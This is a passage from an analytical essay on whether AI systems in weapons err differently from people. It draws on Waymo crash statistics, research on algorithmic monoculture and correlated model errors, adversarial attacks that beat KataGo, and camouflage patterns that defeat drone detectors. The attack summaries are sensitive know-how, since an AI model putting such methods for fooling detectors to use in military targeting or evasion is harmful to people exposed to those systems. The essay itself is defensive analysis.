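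A simpler test in the same paper gives better evidence by directly comparing how many errors of severity 3 or more each model makes. Wang found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B err on 60.7% and 59.2% of questions, but Llama makes 9,750 of these severe errors per million questions and Qwen makes 3,252. Their slopes are almost equal, at 1.00 and 1.05, so the slope may not reveal even a threefold difference in severe errors between models with similar accuracy.

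These counts are probably too high. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human expert agreed with only 22% of the AI judges' scores of 3 or more. Wang is also an independent researcher working alone, and a language model wrote the questions.

Several checks that Wang had specified in advance failed. When Wang merged the nine levels of the severity scale into five, the new ranking of models by slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. In another check, Wang used the slope on easy questions to predict severe errors on hard ones. The predicted ranking of models had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual ranking, below the 0.75 Wang had required. The predicted number of severe errors was too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 models, and within that factor for the other four. The slopes on easy and hard questions were similar, but models made more errors at every level of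 severity on hard questions. A weapon's record on easy targets could similarly understate its severe errors on hard ones.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that better machines make rarer but worse errors. Among 14 models with a conventional design, larger ones tended to have lower slopes (a rank correlation of −0.56), which seems to support the idea. But the correlation reverses to +0.84 when every model has the same cut-off of 1.5. The raw counts don't support the idea either. Gemma-3-4B made about 63,000 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions, while the much larger Gemma-3-27B made about 5,800. This comparison is also uncertain, because one of the two AI judges often failed to score the small models' answers.

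### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer by far the largest comparison of people and machines, and it goes against the claim. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. For the first 220.6 million of those miles, up to March 2026, Waymo gives the rates in detail:

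| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo or the equivalent human-driven car | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Over this distance, human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. Roughly 6% of the human drivers' injury crashes were this severe, compared with 2% of Waymo's. If Waymo's share had also been 6%, we would expect about nine severe crashes, and three or fewer would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Waymo's injury crashes therefore seem both rarer and milder.

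Older data show the same pattern. When the fleet had driven about 22 million miles, *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* (Highways News) reported 48% fewer crashes known to the police, 73% fewer with injuries and 84% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

The human figures come from police records of passenger cars in the same areas, on the types of road that Waymo used. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo would still have 73% fewer injury crashes. The correction also can't explain why Waymo's crashes are milder, since removing it would raise the severe share of human injury crashes from 6% to about 9%.

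These human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat, but Waymo says nobody has reliable figures for how far such drivers travel and how often they crash. The average driver is also the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace current traffic, much as Heller wants to compare weapons with real soldiers instead of ideal ones.

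The crash figures include every crash regardless of fault, so they do not measure machine error alone. Of Waymo's roughly 157 injury crashes, 73 were front-to-rear collisions and 13 were collisions between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 340. When the fleet had driven 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed its 45 most serious recent crashes. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a mistake by the driving software. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have fewer severe crashes, but they are weaker evidence of how severe the software's own mistakes are.

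Waymo has an interest in good results, but it must report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, and others have checked its record. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a peer-reviewed study of over 56 million driverless miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own count. It found 64 driverless crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

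The number of severe crashes is still small. Waymo confirms each one from a police report and leaves out crashes whose reports it hasn't yet obtained, so the count of three could rise. A count of nine would still be 82% below the human figure.

Deaths are too few to compare. Waymo doesn't list them separately from serious injuries, but at most three crashes were fatal, because only three were severe. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these streets, they would average 2.7 over 270 million miles. A fleet that was just as deadly would have none about 7% of the time, so even a record with no fatal crashes would be weak evidence that the fleet kills fewer people. Firm proof would take many more miles.

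The record also covers only driving on city roads that the company has mapped beforehand, as analysts point out (Quartz, 2026). And because the data consist almost entirely of separate crashes, they can't show what would happen if a fault affected many cars at once.

### Comparisons that include people

Of these three comparisons, only Waymo's gives separate rates of severe outcomes for people and machines, and the machine does better at every level of severity. NOHARM also tests doctors, and the best model in its first version had a better severity-weighted score than they did, but a model could score well and still make a few terrible errors. ERRORQUAKE doesn't test people and shows only that a model's error rate doesn't determine how many severe errors it makes. None of the three gives evidence that machines make rarer but more severe errors than people.

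The claim could still be true of weapons, for which nobody has published such a comparison. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI weapons to share the faults of driverless cars, including hidden ones that appear only in real use. She recommends rigorous testing on physical ranges instead of a ban, and warns that simulation alone could miss catastrophic failures. Waymo's cars drive in ordinary traffic every day, so the company can find and fix many hidden faults while their consequences are small, but an army has far fewer chances to do this before a war.

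## Are machine errors more alike than human errors?

An algorithm can make better choices than each of its users would make alone and still lower the combined quality of their choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decisions rely on the same or very similar models. Most of its critics had feared a shock that makes every copy fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result holds without such a shock, so it should worry even people who care only about averages.

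Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those left. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks her first 65% of the time, second 22% and last 13%. The two recruiters err independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

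| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 44.5% | 89.0% |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 47.7% with the algorithm, 42.7% without | 90.4% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.5% | 87.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and end up worse off than if neither had. When the firms use recruiters, the first recruiter overlooks her 40% of the time. The second then judges independently and prefers her to the other remaining applicant 72.5% of the time, so both miss her in only 40% × 27.5% = 11% of cases. When the firms share the algorithm, they use the same ranking, so both miss her whenever it puts her last, which happens 13% of the time.

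The general proof follows a firm whose rival already uses the algorithm, and asks what happens as the algorithm improves:

1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a recruiter, the firm does better with its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the rival's. This is an assumption, which holds in many standard models of ranking errors.
2. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better with the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good.
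3. At that point, a firm on the algorithm gets exactly what its own recruiter would get against a rival on the algorithm. That is less than its recruiter would get against a rival's recruiter, because a more accurate rival takes better applicants.
4. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. This remains true for a slightly better algorithm, which both firms strictly prefer.

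The loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three applicants, the shared algorithm lowers the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four applicants, the value to each firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears in one standard model of ranking errors, and in some cases with 15 applicants a shared ranking is better than independent ones of equal accuracy. A shared algorithm can also make up for the loss by being much more accurate. If the algorithm in the table put the outstanding applicant last only 10% of the time, two firms using it would hire her more often than two recruiters would.

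### How often different models make the same mistake

An army can avoid identical copies by buying from several developers, but this helps only if the developers' models err differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice results. One covered 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark, and the other 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

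When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, and models with the same basic architecture agreed 7.6 points more often on Hugging Face. Models of similar size also agreed more. Accuracy mattered more than developer on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company has announced any link between the two models.

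Random picking is too low a baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If two deciders err independently but each picks the three wrong answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, they will agree on 54% of the questions they both get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key also raise agreement, since accurate models all give the right answer and the key marks them all wrong. The study didn't test people on these questions, so it can't show whether people would agree less than models.

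Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate, since some applicants were probably unsuited to the job and good models should agree on that.

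*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) includes people in its comparison of forecasting errors. It tested three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the earlier formula for the effective number of judges, three such models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that figure doesn't follow from the formula in the paper.

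The human forecasters' combined forecast had a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.084, much better than the best model's 0.161. But this compares a crowd of at least 20 people with single models, so it doesn't show how alike the individual people's errors were. Spiro didn't measure error correlations between people on these questions, but says they are typically 0.1 to 0.3, a range from a 2014 study of forecasting crowds.

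The comparison with that range is risky because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. All forecasters face the same outcome, so whatever nobody could have foreseen counts as a shared error. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing about them independently give figures scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, although the forecasters share no source or method. Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect, and human forecasters would show it too.

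Spiro also found signs that models learn their errors from people. On questions from before the release of ChatGPT, people and models overestimated the chances of the same kinds of events, and both put the chances of technological events 25 points too high on average. Across five topics, their biases had a correlation of 0.87. But five topics are very few, and the resemblance disappeared on the 60 questions from after the release. If the resemblance is real, a human reviewer will share some of a model's errors even if they have never used the model.

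Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave people and newer models the same 3,957 tasks, such as judging whether a plan was dangerous or a message deceptive. They chose tasks that models found hard. Three online workers judged each task separately, and their most common answer counted as the human committee's. The correlation in which tasks were answered correctly was 0.41 between the human committees and a model, and 0.60 between the two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

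The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds. The two models were both wrong on 25.1% of the test tasks, while a model and a committee of three people were both wrong on 21 to 22%. Replacing the second model with a committee therefore removed three or four joint errors per 100 tasks. The committees' errors were also correlated with the machine's. Over all the tasks, the committees and Sonnet were both wrong 22% of the time, compared with an expected 13% if their errors were independent.

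Shi and colleagues also showed some workers the models' suggestions, and these workers' errors became more like the models'. On tasks that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, compared with only 20.6% for committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. A different kind of help from Gemini had a similar effect. The researchers didn't assign workers to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

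The study provides good evidence that a model's errors are more like another model's than like people's. It does not report a correlation between two human committees, so we can't tell from it whether people's errors are less alike than machines'.

### People err together too

The programming experiments described earlier allow a rough comparison, because Ron and colleagues' AI agents worked on the same anti-missile task as Knight and Leveson's students. Majority votes among three programs removed 66% of the agents' failures and would have removed at least 94% of the students'. On average, a single student program failed on about 702 inputs per million, and a pair failed together on about 13. A vote of three goes wrong only if at least one of its three pairs fails together, so the students' votes would have failed on at most 39 inputs per million. By this measure the machines' errors were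 more alike, but this is only one task, and one shared mistake probably caused most of the failures that remained after the agents' votes.

But the students also shared many mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that the theory of monoculture usually treats human decision-makers as independent, even though people share a culture, biases and sources of information. Hiring managers, for instance, tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. If one firm underrates an applicant for her accent, the next firm is likely to do the same.

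Armies deliberately make people more alike through shared training and doctrine that requires every crew to treat the same behaviour as hostile. A junior officer who doubts a target may keep quiet if everyone else seems sure. If a commander wrongly declares everyone in a valley hostile, a thousand soldiers may repeat the mistake. This further weakens Scharre's claim that such mass errors are extremely unlikely among soldiers. But each soldier can still see that the people in front of him are farmers and hold fire, which a thousand copies of a faulty program won't do. How often soldiers do this is a separate question, and there is no measured correlation between soldiers' errors to compare with the figures for models.

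Even a modest shared error changes the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, in which people erred independently. Suppose that in one run out of 100, a false report misleads half the people, while the rest err at the usual 5% rate. That run causes 5,250 units of harm, and the people's expected harm rises from 500 units per run to about 548. The machine's worst run, at 10,000 units, is then about twice as bad as the people's worst run instead of nearly twenty times as bad.

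### Objections to the worry about monoculture

Raghavan helped prove the original theorem, but he and Hedden now think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. Many critics fear that if all employers use one algorithm, anyone it ranks low will be shut out of work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs stays the same, so does the number of people without one. Firms that share a ranking can't all hire the person at the top, so they have to move down the list.

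Hedden and Raghavan's other main reply is that a shared algorithm can itself be an ensemble. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 applicants whose quality each firm could only estimate. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate, but firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did best. Average quality falls when information is lost, and pooling can prevent that loss. They concede that this may be impractical, since someone still has to produce all the separate estimates. They add that competition limits the damage, because a firm profits from finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

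They take more seriously the objection that a monoculture may stop learning. If a platform that every employer uses ranks a good applicant too low, nobody hires her or discovers the mistake. In their simulations, people took turns choosing between two options of unknown quality. Society identified the better option more often when people formed separate groups that each learned only from their own results. An army whose drones all ignore one type of vehicle could also fail to learn, because it would get no results that reveal the error.

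These replies concern average quality in markets like hiring, and they apply poorly to weapons. Once one firm hires a candidate, other firms can't, but every drone in a fleet can strike the same wrong kind of building. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture is more likely to shut people out when several decision-makers can choose the same person, as when every film jury can honour the same actor. Their simulations also don't include shared faults. An ensemble that every weapon uses may be more accurate than any of its members, but a defect in the software that combines their answers would affect every weapon.

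Using the same program at every decision point can still protect people who are judged many times. Suppose that a civilian bus passes ten armed posts, and each has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a threat and destroying it. If the posts err independently, the chance that the bus is destroyed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If all ten use the same program and it judges the bus the same way each time, the chance is 2%. But if ten different buses each pass one post, sharing a program doesn't reduce the average loss, which is 0.2 buses either way, and a fault that affects all the posts at once could destroy all ten buses.

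### One fault in many copies

Models from different developers may fail on the same difficult cases, but those cases can turn up at different times and places. With identical copies, a single event can also expose the same weakness in all of them at once. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city and its traffic lights went dark.

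Waymo designed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. On the day of the San Francisco outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to a company statement in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). So many cars requested confirmation at once that the answers came late, and cars waited in the road with their hazard lights on.

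Waymo's robotaxis made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's later review of city records. People had to move about 60 cars by hand. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the firefighters heading to the substation by several minutes. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, reports that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, which means up to two long stops per car on average. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to another fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

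Each stop was cautious on its own, and a single waiting car does little harm. The trouble came from many cars waiting at once. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually get 10. If a power cut raises that to 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and with staff still answering 40 a minute, the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

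The cars were waiting for people, so the human check was part of the shared failure. Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, called for backup remote staff for such emergencies. A team that approves strikes for many drones could face a similar queue in a mass attack, when every drone needs approval at once.

None of these accounts includes the number of times human drivers blocked the road that day, and the streets were already congested. The stalls also hardly affect the crash figures that make Waymo look much safer than human drivers, because blocking an ambulance doesn't count as a crash.

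A second supplier would help against some shared errors more than others. If half of the robotaxis had come from a company with its own software and remote staff, a queue at Waymo would not have stopped those cars. But if both companies' models had learned from similar data and mistook the same unusual object for an empty road, the second supplier would have helped very little. An army that buys from two suppliers should therefore test both systems on the same targets to see which errors they share. It also has to look for single events, such as a lost signal or an overloaded control room, that could disable every copy at once.

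## Are machines easier to deceive than human observers?

In war, an enemy who discovers a machine's fault can trigger it on purpose, so a rare error can become common. Its frequency then depends on how often the enemy tries and how often the attempts succeed.

Let *e* be the error rate on ordinary cases, *s* the share of cases in which the enemy tries a trick, and *a* the share of tricks that succeed. The overall error rate is

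(1 − *s*)*e* + *sa*

Suppose a machine errs on 0.1% of ordinary cases and people err on 5%. The enemy's best trick against the machine works 90% of the time, and his best trick against people works 30% of the time. Without deception, people err fifty times as often as the machine. If the enemy tries a trick in 20% of cases, the machine errs in 18.1% of all cases and people err in 10%. The two are equally accurate if he tries one in about 7.6% of cases. These figures are invented, and real ones would require measuring how often the best trick works against each, which an ordinary accuracy test doesn't do.

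Machines and people tend to be deceived by different things. An image-recognition program labels an image based on patterns of pixels, and some patterns that mean nothing to a person change the label. People are more often misled by plausible things, such as a realistic replica or a report that fits their expectations, especially when they are tired or rushed.

### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

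The clearest measurements come from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained another program by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program could test how KataGo would respond to any position, but it had no access to KataGo's internal parameters and could make only legal moves.

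KataGo plays much better than the best humans when it examines about 4,000 possible future positions before each move. At that setting, the attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

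The attacking program is so bad at Go that amateurs beat it. Game theorists describe KataGo's weakness as exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent does against a player than against perfect play. If two perfect players would each win half their games, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness.

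In the main attack, KataGo forms a large ring of stones, which the attacking program surrounds and captures all at once. Amateurs easily learn to recognise the danger, and an experienced player can teach a novice to avoid it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A system that called in a person only when KataGo's confidence was low would therefore often have done so too late.

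One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

The weakness wasn't limited to KataGo. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, but people who understood its strategy beat both. An army that buys a second system from another supplier may be protected against a trick developed for the first system and reused unchanged, but less protected against an enemy who understands why the trick works.

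Human scrutiny may not be enough to find such flaws. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this one. A computer search found it, although people could easily recognise it afterwards. The search required extensive practice against a copy of KataGo. An enemy may not be able to practise against a weapon in this way unless he captures one or obtains its software.

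### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with threatened rings of stones. The original attacking program soon lost nearly every game against the new versions. After more training, the attacking program won 47% of 400 games against one of these versions, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued in the meantime. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Some people suspected that KataGo had trouble with large rings because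 a convolutional network builds up its assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods.

| Defence | Games lost to attacks known beforehand | Games lost to newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | None | 91% at 512 positions per move, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 positions per move, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 positions per move | 78% at 65,536 positions per move |

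In the last column, the percentages for the first two defences come from different attacks. Those for KataGo's own training also come from two successive versions of the program. The attack that won 91% of its games was new. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks still used rings, with variations that a person would find minor and no harder to defend against.

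The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack. One attack on the program trained in nine rounds won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. An army could therefore quickly protect its weapons against a known trick, but an enemy could still succeed by finding a single new one.

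In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. This lowered the original attack's chance of success from 70.4% to 23.9% on 24 games from the first study. The result is encouraging, but all three earlier defences also did well against attacks known beforehand.

Go should be easy to defend because an attacker can only place stones or pass, whereas soldiers on a battlefield can wear, paint or build almost anything.

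### Camouflage against detectors

Armies increasingly search drone footage with detectors, programs that find and label objects in images. Researchers often measure a detector by its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many of the objects it finds and how many of its detections are correct.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, tested detectors on real photographs in which vehicles had been digitally recoloured to blend in with their surroundings. On aerial photographs of cars, one detector's average precision fell from 98.3 to 18.3. The scores of two detectors that the researchers hadn't used to design the patterns also fell, from over 95 to between 19 and 39.

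*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the Fraunhofer research organisation in Germany, tested patterns that used only colours and shapes like those of ordinary military camouflage. In computer-generated scenes, a person detector's average precision was 70 with random patterns and 26 with the study's pattern in the same colours, so the arrangement of the shapes caused the drop. The same arrangement in other colours lost most of its effect, which suggests that fading, mud or evening light could weaken it. The average drop also varied between detectors, from 18 to 51 points.

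These results come from edited or computer-generated images. A pattern on real clothing also has to work after printing and despite folds in the cloth, changing light and the loss of detail at a distance. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed a person wearing them from a drone. In their digital tests, the detector the pattern was designed to defeat missed 93% of the people, while seven others missed between 40% and 96%. Another pattern, designed against a different detector, worked less well on the others, one of which missed only 14% of the people wearing it. The researchers report that the printed clothing remained effective outdoors as the wearer moved and the drone's distance and angle changed.

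A high miss rate per image may give less protection than it seems to. Suppose a detector misses a person wearing the pattern in 93% of images. If its misses were independent, it would miss him in all of 30 images 11% of the time. That figure would rise to 93% if the detector always missed him in either all 30 images or none. Video frames taken moments apart look much alike, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

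Another outdoor test had a weaker result. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) put printed decals on vehicles and photographed them from above. Their simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%. The physical test detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out a rate of up to 13.3%, so it doesn't contradict the simulation. They also found that much of the apparent success of such patterns against detectors comes from covering part of the vehicle, which any decal of the same size would do. Studies that don't test another decal of the same size for comparison may overstate the pattern's effect.

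Earlier research is mixed on whether digital attacks on aerial detectors also work physically. Shrestha and colleagues cite two studies in which physical attacks were much harder or weaker than digital ones, and another in which the attack also worked on real cars. Fang and colleagues projected their patterns onto small 3D-printed models and saw a clear drop in the detector's confidence, but this was an indoor test. The digital figures are therefore better read as what an enemy might achieve under good conditions than as what he should expect in the field.

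People can sometimes deceive machines without a computer-designed pattern. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of a system for detecting people. Engineers had spent six days training it on marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they moved under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

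A human guard would surely have noticed a walking box. But this is an anecdote from Phil Root, a DARPA official, about a system trained for only a few days, so it can't be used to estimate how often a finished product would fail. It does illustrate the earlier point about gaps in training data, since the system had learned to recognise people walking, and few of these marines walked normally.

Russia seems to have used a similar trick. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to identify an aircraft. A person looking at the same image can still recognise the bomber. Snow can also lower recognition rates without any enemy deception, as the US military has seen with its image-analysis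 system Maven.

Newer networks may be harder to fool. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) added adversarial patches, small patterns that could be printed as stickers, to photographs. The patches had been designed to defeat a set of older networks. The accuracy of one of those networks fell from 76% to 30%, while a vision transformer's fell only from 85% to 83%. None of the patches was designed for the transformer, and the Go experiments give reason to expect that one that was would do more damage.

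Kumar and Agarwal also tested programs that detect the patches. The best of these were right about 99% of the time when they had trained on the same patch. Different types of network did best on familiar and unfamiliar patches, so an army that chose its defence by testing it against known patches could choose one that is not the best against new ones.

### Do the same patterns deceive people?

Yan and colleagues say their clothing deceives both people and machines, but they don't report a test with human observers. They measured how closely the pattern's colours matched the background. Fang and colleagues did ask people which of three methods best matched a vehicle to its surroundings. People chose the researchers' method 53% of the time when it imitated the immediate background, and 85% when it imitated something typical of the scene, such as trees. The camouflage therefore looked more natural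 than the alternatives, but these preferences don't show how often a person would fail to notice the vehicle.

Good camouflage should deceive both machines and human observers to some extent. The Fraunhofer study describes work by Van der Burg and colleagues, who found that designers can use standard detectors instead of people to test how well a camouflage pattern hides someone, although the detectors and people agreed less at close range. An army therefore can't assume that whatever hides a soldier from a machine leaves him visible to a person.

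People seem to be slightly sensitive even to patterns made only for machines. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in ways that fooled several image-recognition networks. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. As a control, the researchers added the same alterations upside down, which disturbs a picture just as much but no longer favours the wrong label. People made fewer mistakes on these pictures than on those with the upright alterations.

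Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture, each altered to make machines classify it as a different object, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels on a 256-level scale.

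The effect was much weaker on people than on machines. An altered picture of a vase can make a network classify it as a cat with high confidence. A person still sees a vase and only leans slightly towards one version when forced to choose. An officer who has time to look is unlikely to order a strike because of such a pattern, though the first experiment suggests that a rushed officer is more vulnerable.

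### Dummies and decoys against people

People have been deceived in war far more often than machines, because until recently there were no machines to deceive. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and a famous commander, General Patton. Double agents sent reports supporting the story. German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings because they expected a second, larger invasion there. Historians tend to give the agents more credit than the dummy craft, because few German aircraft got close enough to photograph the craft. The deception worked largely because it confirmed what the Germans already believed.

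During NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces built fake artillery from logs and old truck wheels, and stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a bridge, which NATO aircraft bombed repeatedly. Barry and Thomas (2000), in Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, reported that Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks, compared with the Pentagon's first claim of about 120. NATO's review had put the number of tanks hit at 93, and the Pentagon disputed the article. Decoys can explain only part of any gap between the tanks claimed and the wrecks found, because pilots can also count the same tank twice and soldiers can tow wrecks away.

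Ukraine has built wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. In August 2022, the Washington Post reported a Ukrainian official's claim that the replicas had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drones had spotted the replicas and sent their positions to ships, which fired the missiles. Nobody has published how many replicas the Russians saw and ignored, so the success rate is unknown.

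The human record therefore shows that people can be deceived on a large scale, but it has no figure comparable to KataGo's 97% or a detector's 93%. It also isn't clear that machines would have done better. From high altitude, a log on wheels may look the same as a gun to any observer, and an image-recognition program trained on real guns would probably be fooled too.

Machines seem easier than people to deceive with images but harder to deceive with stories. An enemy can use realistic decoys against a machine, as well as patterns that a person would ignore or find absurd. But an image detector doesn't take into account General Patton's reputation or where an invasion is expected, so a false story can mislead it only by affecting its data or the orders of the people who use it.

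A successful trick is also easier to reuse against machines, because identical copies share the weakness until engineers fix it. A soldier who has attacked one wooden decoy launcher can warn his unit to look more carefully at the next. But he can only do this if he learns that he was fooled, and the pilots who bombed a plastic bridge from high altitude may not have learned that.

### When a human observer helps

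Suppose a trick fools a machine 90% of the time, and a person must approve each strike. If the trick is a meaningless pattern that makes the machine label a bus as a tank, a person who looks at the image may be fooled only 5% of the time, so about 4.5% of attempts lead to a wrong strike. If the trick is a realistic decoy that also fools the person in 80% of the cases where it fools the machine, 72% of attempts lead to a wrong strike.

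Adding another person may not help much against the decoy. In experiments with distorted photographs, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* found that people's errors were more like other people's than any model's were. This suggests that a replica that fools one officer will often fool the next, although the distortions weren't attempts to deceive. The result also supports pairing a person with a machine instead of a second person, if the trick depends on how either the person or the machine interprets the image.

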